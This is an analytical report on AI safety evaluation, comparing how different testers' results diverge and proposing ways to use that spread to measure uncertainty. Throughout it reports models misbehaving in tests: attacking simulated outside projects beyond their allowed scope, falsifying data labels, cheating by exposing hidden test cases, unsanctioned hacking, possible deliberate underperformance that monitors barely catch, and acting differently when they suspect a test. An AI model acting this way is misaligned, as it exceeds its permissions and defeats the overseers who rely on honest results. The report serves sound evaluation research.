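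*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a summary by Gooding of the security company Socket, describes the outside tests. AISI chose hard hacking challenges on which earlier attempts had failed and made it look as if the internet was available by accident. Other AI systems simulated the responses, so nothing real was attacked. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

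One sentence in the instructions therefore changed AISI's result by a factor of 30. OpenAI's 0% and AISI's 12% are both rates of overstepping, but each is specific to the situation tested and the wording used. They are more like a 1-in-100 loss estimate for Texas and one for Florida than two estimates for Texas.

Apollo Research studied another kind of misconduct in the same system. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. This is consistent with OpenAI's view that Astra behaves better, but Apollo declined to draw strong conclusions from it. Apollo had only three days for testing, and in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's output indicated awareness of being evaluated.

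### The software around the system

A harness is the software an AI system needs to receive information and carry out its actions. The choice of harness is part of elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out what a system can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* measures unusually clearly how much this choice matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize ran Astra on them with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a system carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

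| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares systems from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter gives each system the features that its own developer built for it. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9%, a Provider Adapter score, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW pointed out the mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that it had printed the comparison too. Astra scored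 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had already objected to Sol's low score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a re-run of Sol that retained the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The 99.95% is self-reported and may be based on a different set of games.

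Elicitation may also explain why evaluators differ on whether Astra can break into well-defended software. According to Gooding, OpenAI supplied source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts supervised the work but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

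The targets differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. A working attack is stronger evidence about Astra's abilities, however, because it proves that the system can carry out that attack, while a failed one may only mean that the evaluator gave it too little time or too few tools.

### How to count an attempt

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public system on the same harness. Some of Sol's submissions, for example, contained code that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR's estimate depends on how it scores the cheating attempts.

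| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none stated |

The interval for the usual rule contains neither of the other estimates. Like a catastrophe model vendor's interval, it doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of assumptions.

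Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. According to the same article, Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of 16 hours or more, so Sol ranks below it under METR's usual rule and far above it if cheating counts as success.

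METR calls none of the three figures robust. It reported an interval of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI system. The upper end of that interval is about five times the lower end, compared with eight times for Sol under the usual rule.

Evaluators that agree to count cheating as failure must also detect it equally well for their results to be comparable. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and warns that its cheating figures are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

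Evaluators also differ in how many attempts they allow. In the tests that Epoch AI collected, AISI reports the average success rate of a single attempt. OpenAI counts one of its cyber ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic allows eight attempts in a test on financial software. If a system solves a task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it scores 10% on that task under AISI's rule, 81% with 16 attempts and 57% with eight.

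### Ten runs

The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and the second in six of ten. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate is wide, at 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. If the versions were equally good and the nine completions had fallen at random among the 20 runs, a gap of three or more would have appeared 37% of the time.

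An evaluator would need about 42 runs of each version to detect a true difference between 30% and 60% four times out of five. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that these systems read and write, which may be why AISI stopped at ten.

There is other evidence that the newer version is better, and it is needed, because the completions of The Last Ones would not have been enough on their own. The newer version completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other system had completed that range. Epoch AI's index also supports this conclusion.

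GPT-5.5's results also vary between reports. It completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in three of ten according to a later article, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. On AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, Digital Watch gives GPT-5.5 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73%. That drop, which might be due to chance or to a change in tasks or settings, is larger than the gap between the two models in Digital Watch's report.

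Counting events instead of runs can make a sample look larger than it is. In another exercise, AISI tested seven systems on two cyber ranges in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers thought the actions belonged to a few connected behaviours. The 17-to-2 split is therefore much weaker evidence of a difference between the two systems than it looks.

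Chance does not explain every gap. AISI saw 60 oversteps in 499 runs without a rule against internet use and 2 in 500 runs with it, a difference that would essentially never occur if the rule had no effect.

### Running the same test together

The closest AI equivalent to the four models on the Texas coast would be several evaluators testing one system on the same tasks. Government institutes have come close to this in three joint exercises. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reports on its February 2025 exercise, which compared AI graders with human ones across languages.

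The third exercise was the largest, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report it in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore ran the main tests and teams from other countries marked the transcripts in their own languages, so any disagreement over those transcripts came from the marking. France and Korea also ran variations with other systems or settings. Two AI graders marked the transcripts as well. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

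The human annotators weren't a perfect standard. They disagreed, for instance, over whether unblocking a website is always unsafe and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor. The same report also gives one English pass rate as 57.1% in the Canadian team's appendix and as 60% in the French team's.

For the cyber part, the UK, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office ran two open systems on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task. Each institute then varied different settings, so the exercise was more a study of methods than a repeated measurement.

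Changing the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools made no significant difference to the success rate. Raising the temperature, which makes a system's output more random, lowered the score of one system, but the report identifies one system in its statistical analysis and the other in its summary. The choice of task set mattered most, which is a concern for anyone comparing evaluators that use different tasks.

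Each system solved about half the tasks in the easier set in some attempts and failed them in others (49% for one system and 57% for the other). Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Extra attempts add no new tasks, so, like extra simulated years in a catastrophe model, they reduce only the noise from random draws.

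In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public systems and published the findings on the same day. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) reports OpenAI's.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own systems or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. Because each company used its own tests, the exercise gives little basis for measuring how far their judgements differ. Bowman and colleagues also say that their absolute scores aren't meaningful, since the scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. The companies sensibly exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, but this made the two reports less independent. RMS's range for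 Hurricane Irene was less independent for a similar reason, since RMS published it after its rivals had published theirs.

### Errors that evaluators may share

If every evaluator makes the same error, it doesn't show up in the differences between their scores, just as with the hurricane vendors. AI evaluators have a good deal in common, so they may make the same errors.

Many independent evaluators use AI systems as graders. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two systems give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, two systems picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The paper finds that systems' errors are correlated, especially for accurate systems and for those that share a developer or base architecture. If that holds, more accurate graders will be less independent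 of one another.

The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and may attract good systems for that reason. Part of the correlation would then come from the questions rather than from a flaw the systems share. Either way, a grader that makes the same mistake as the system it is marking will miss that mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that AI graders also tend to favour systems similar to themselves.

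In 2025, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 to grade both companies' systems. It gave OpenAI's o3 good marks, which suggests that any favouritism towards Anthropic's own systems was not overwhelming. In the joint exercise, the two AI graders were more lenient than the humans in most languages but stricter in Mandarin.

Evaluators also share tasks and software. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have reported results on the same cyber test by Irregular, according to Epoch AI. The joint exercise used the American institute's implementation of Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks. CAISI tested DeepSeek with an agent from Inspect, the UK institute's software.

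A fault in a shared component can mislead everyone who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, another public set, have descriptions too vague to solve as intended. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one system's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Public tasks can also raise scores. OpenAI warned that Astra may have scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from known browser flaws, partly because it had seen flaws from the test in training. On one task, Astra recalled a different flaw and used that instead.

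The same contractors serve several evaluators too. Irregular also helped AISI develop some of its hardest tasks. In August 2026, Axios reported that Irregular had uncovered a test in which OpenAI's systems had internet access by mistake. The systems broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional company.

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR also used benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, along with the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not far beyond other systems. This was reasonable, but it means METR's overall judgement relies partly on information from OpenAI.

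The hardest error to find would be one caused by the tested system itself. If Astra covertly underperformed on purpose, every evaluator's score would be too low, and OpenAI wrote that "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." In tests where Astra was explicitly told to hide deliberate underperformance, one of OpenAI's monitoring methods caught less than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another.

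A system's awareness of being tested could bias results in either direction. If Astra oversteps less when it detects an evaluation, every evaluator's measured rate is too low. AISI raises the opposite possibility, that Astra attacked the simulated projects because it recognised them as simulated, and is running further experiments to test this.

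## Could disagreement among AI evaluators measure uncertainty?

Insurers can check their models against at least a century of hurricanes, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks. A second opinion ought therefore to be worth more to someone judging an AI system than to an insurer. A second round of testing should also cost little compared with building the system.

As with catastrophe models, a gap between two teams' answers also sets a minimum for the larger of their errors. If one answer is four times the other, at least one team is wrong by a factor of two or more.

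A brief search found no published proposal to use the spread between evaluation organisations' results as insurers use the spread between models, so the case for doing so is inferred from insurance practice. The closest published idea concerns automatic graders. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) applies two graders to the same AI responses and counts how often their verdicts differ. If they differ often, the reported success rate of an attack depends on the choice of grader, whichever grader is right. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessors who use their own methods to check whether a developer's safety conclusion holds up, but not to estimate how uncertain it is.

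### A common unit

The factor-of-two argument works only if the teams estimate the same quantity. The four Texas models did, but a 40% score on a set of hacking tasks does not mean that any event outside the test has a 40% chance of happening. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means in the context of the test.

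Models of the harm itself could supply a common unit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the organisation SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks, including ransomware attacks on small companies. Each estimates a yearly loss:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

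Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups each attack 20 small companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If an AI system brings in 25 more groups and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss becomes $24 million.

The real models divide an attack into steps. Experts estimate how much each step would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two public hacking tests. The result corresponds to an insurer's average annual loss. If two evaluators measured different test scores, they could run both scores through the model and compare the estimated losses in dollars.

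The weak point is the conversion from scores to dollars. Nine security experts and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted to play five different experts, made the estimates for one ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The factors multiply, so if two are each 70% lower, the total is about 11 times smaller. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places, so at least one group was wrong by more than a factor of three there.

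Both groups considered the same tasks, so that gap reflects uncertainty about what solving them would mean for real attacks, not about what any AI system can do. If two evaluators convert their scores with the same risk model, the spread between their results does not include that uncertainty.

The experts' own margins of error were not a reliable guide either. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider margins when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The researchers note that all the experts could be far from the truth and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

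Even reliable versions of SaferAI's distributions would not give a 1-in-100 loss. They show the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss but not the chance of an exceptionally bad year, which an insurer can read from an exceedance probability curve. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds some amount.

A second model now exists, but it isn't fully independent. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, based the basic structure of their cyber model partly on the one from Murray's team. They put the cost of cybercrime without AI at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chose illustrative values for most of the other inputs. When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to produce a defensible number. A common unit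 therefore looks possible for cybercrime, but not yet for engineered pandemics.

Their paper also shows how companies can seem to disagree without disputing any fact. OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber risk describes what a system can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the expected harm, so the same system could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

### The system can change and can notice the test

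RMS's version 11 changed the estimates of hurricane losses, but the hurricanes stayed the same. In AI, both the tests and the systems being tested change, so an evaluator's accuracy on last year's system is weaker evidence of its accuracy on this year's. This makes a long track record hard to build.

AI evaluators have a large advantage over insurers because they can repeat the experiment. AISI can run GPT-6 Astra another 500 times, while an insurer can't get another century of storm records on demand. A short storm record leaves uncertainty in catastrophe models, but evaluators can mostly remove the same kind of uncertainty from a fixed AI test by paying for more runs.

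Repeating a test doesn't show whether it resembles the situations that matter. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings tested.

An AI system, unlike a storm, may also suspect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo Research test in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores might block its release. It answered correctly anyway, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. If a system behaves well because it suspects a test, two evaluators can get the same misleadingly good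 result.

### Why the highest result often counts for more

Weak elicitation can only make an AI system look less capable than it is, whereas a catastrophe model's estimate can be too high or too low. OpenAI reports that when AISI raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top budget. A team that stopped at 10 million tokens would have a less complete measurement of the system, not a rival opinion about it, and the average of the two results would describe neither budget.

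For the same reason, Astra's working browser attack in OpenAI's test counts for more than its failure against hardened targets in Irregular's.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled human about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Scores also rise when test questions leak into a system's training. The highest of several results is partly luck, just as the lowest estimate from several catastrophe models is. With three equally good teams and normal errors, the highest result averages 0.85 standard deviations above the teams' common mean. Another team should repeat that result, or at least read the transcripts, before anyone relies on it.

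This rule suits questions about what a system can do, but not how often it misbehaves, because the highest rate may come from the most provocative test. AISI's 12% for Astra shows that attacks on outside projects are possible, but an office that always prohibits internet use would want to know about the 0.4% that AISI found when internet use was prohibited.

### An obstacle that no test includes

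*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that evaluators can't watch an amateur use AI to build a biological weapon. They can instead test whether the system helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. If what amateurs lack is practical laboratory skill, every evaluator who uses such an exam will overestimate the danger, and their scores may still agree closely. Similarly, the insurers' three models agreed that tsunami losses would be zero, but they all underestimated the risk.

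Evaluators can also agree closely just because they ran the same test properly. Epoch AI found that most developers' own scores on the GPQA science questions closely match its independent ones. That is good evidence that the developers reported honestly, but it doesn't tell us anything about harm.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by using different proxies. One could set an exam, another could run a trial in which novices attempt safe laboratory work with and without the AI system, and a third could ask the system to plan the work. If the system does well in the exam but doesn't help the novices, that disagreement is evidence about what is holding the novices back.

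### How to run a comparison

The joint exercises that government institutes have held so far were not designed to measure uncertainty. In a comparison that could measure it, every team would test the same frozen version of one system. The developer would give them all the same access, including the same token budget, safeguards (or none) and records of the system's reasoning. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that even repeating a developer's own test may require a near-identical version and full documentation, which are often difficult to obtain.

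The teams then need to answer the same question in the same unit, so "Is it good at hacking?" is too vague. They might instead estimate the length of network attack, measured in hours of a skilled human's time, that the system completes in half its attempts on a budget of 100 million tokens. Each team could build different attacks, time human experts on them, and still report a figure in hours.

It is less obvious how much the teams should share. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, suggests that AI companies agree on common methods for running public tests, and compares this with Europe's standard crash ratings for cars. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding-agent software. Shared methods make scores easier to compare, and a good shared harness prevents some weak elicitation. But they also make the teams' errors more alike, which makes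 disagreement between teams a worse measure of uncertainty.

As a reasonable compromise, every team could run a small shared set of tasks and a larger set that it built alone. Gaps between teams' results on the shared set come from software, settings, grading and chance. If the gaps are larger on the private sets, the excess comes mainly from how each team turned the question into tasks. RMS did something similar in Louisiana when it ran two versions of its model on identical houses.

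Each team should commit to its answer and 95% interval before it sees anyone else's. It can do this by saving them in a file and publishing the file's hash, a short code computed from the file that anyone can later use to check that it hasn't changed. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes hashes for test questions and answers, and they would work equally well for results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers much of what the file should contain, such as the elicitation method, the number of runs, and whether the graders knew whose answers they were marking.

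The next step is to subtract the noise:

variance due to methods = variance between teams − average sampling variance within teams

Suppose three teams report 4, 8 and 16 hours. Measured in doublings from one hour, these figures are 2, 3 and 4, and the variance between them is 1. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol spanned three doublings, with the upper end eight times the lower. If all three teams have intervals that wide, and the errors in doublings are roughly normal, the sampling variance is (3 ÷ 3.92)², or 0.59. Sampling error then accounts for 59% of the variance between the teams. With intervals two doublings wide, it accounts for 26%.

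With only three teams, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between them runs from about half the observed figure to about six times it.

The teams can swap components to find the cause of any remaining gap. Insurers can rarely do this with vendors' models. Graders are the easiest to swap because the teams can regrade saved transcripts without running the system again.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured disagreement between evaluators on 2,160 attempts at tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge gave the same verdict on 49% of attempts in the worst combination of system and task type, and 68% in the best. When the judge marked the same attempts again, it repeated its verdict at least 96.5% of the time, so almost none of the disagreement between the two evaluators was due to chance. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI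 Safety Evaluation* (2026) lists other possible causes of such disagreement, including an ambiguous question, a vague policy or a biased automatic grader.

Swapping components explains why the teams' results differ but doesn't show which team is right. Insurers can eventually check their models against claims, and AI evaluators need a substitute for that check. A developer could train several copies of a system to do something the original can't, such as a particular kind of network attack, but only in response to an unusual style of prompt. It would mix these with unmodified copies and ask the teams to report what each copy can do, without telling them which copies were modified.

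This would test the spread in a way that 15 major hurricanes could not. With enough copies, the developer could see whether the teams disagreed more about the copies they got wrong. It could also directly measure how often the teams make the same mistake. Suppose each of three teams misses 30 of 100 planted skills. If their misses are independent, all three should miss about three skills in common, but if they use the same methods, they could miss as many as 30 in common.

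Planted skills may be easier or harder to find than abilities that a system acquired in ordinary training, and a system that underperforms on purpose may hide its skills better. Planted skills also cannot show whether lacking the skill is what keeps an attacker from causing real harm.

### What to conclude from the results

| Evaluators' results | Reasonable conclusion | What could still be wrong |
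|---|---|---|
| All high | The system can do the tasks, and developers should plan as if it could help an attacker until better evidence shows otherwise | Leaked questions, cheating that nobody detected, or tasks that are much easier than the real act |
| All low | Some reassurance, and more if the teams have a good record of finding planted skills | Small budgets, poor tools, or a system that held back |
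| Far apart after subtracting noise | At least one team is wrong or answered a different question; for capabilities, treat the highest confirmed result as a minimum while looking for the cause | The true figure may be above all the results |

The table treats high and low agreement differently, as does the usual rule of thumb. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Righetti that a system which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A system that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to guide an amateur through making a weapon, but giving that guidance takes more than answering such questions.

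The reassuring half of that rule depends on the testers having tried hard enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has some dangerous skill, and that each of three teams would find it 70% of the time if it were there and never reports a skill that isn't there. If all three find nothing and their misses are independent, the chance that the skill exists falls to 0.3%. If they use the same methods and always miss together, it falls only to about 3%. The teams report the same results in both cases, so a regulator would need to know how they work, or how well they detected deliberately planted skills, to recognize this tenfold difference in risk.

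### Will the new rules produce a second opinion?

Disagreement among evaluators can measure uncertainty only if several teams test the same system. AI companies and American states have promised or required much outside scrutiny since the summer of 2026, but none of the rules clearly requires more than one team to test the same system.

The most promising arrangement is voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic can request redactions only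 in a few categories agreed in advance. Anthropic is also talking to other evaluators, including SecureBio and Hugging Face.

Anthropic's systems may therefore soon have several outside evaluators. The company plans to sort them into three tiers with different access and publication rights. This would cause differences between their results that are unrelated to uncertainty about the system. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October.

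Evaluators may also lack independence from the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Such ties could bias evaluators towards low readings, and if several evaluators had them, their results might agree for that reason alone.

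*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 29, 2026 as voluntary. Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a single evaluator would satisfy the accord. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither names a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards. Those standards would make evaluators' results easiest to compare if they covered how results are reported and left the tests to the evaluators.

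CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a California law that requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell the audits it covers without registering, and an auditor can't take on a company if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can check AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. These laws should make auditors easier to find and trust, but they don't appear to require a developer to hire more than one.

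Illinois is the only one of the three states with laws on the most advanced AI that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, its law requires each large developer to hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (DLA Piper, 2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

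A compliance audit mainly checks whether a company did what it said it would, so a pass isn't an estimate of how dangerous its system is. If OpenAI hires one auditor and Anthropic another, the state will have only one opinion of each company and can't measure disagreement about either. A developer that can choose its auditor can also shop for a lenient one, as an insurer can shop for a catastrophe model that gives low loss estimates.

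Government institutes could fill the gap, since they don't depend on developers for their income. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined every member institute's role in the international network's three joint exercises. But it found no published exercise after the one in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part.

Requiring two evaluators would be a small addition to any of these schemes. A state could ask two evaluators to answer the same question about the same frozen system and submit sealed answers, much as S&P preferred two vendors' models for a catastrophe bond. It could perhaps do this only for systems close to a danger threshold. Finding evaluators may be harder. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC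 that it is still unclear who will pay for them.
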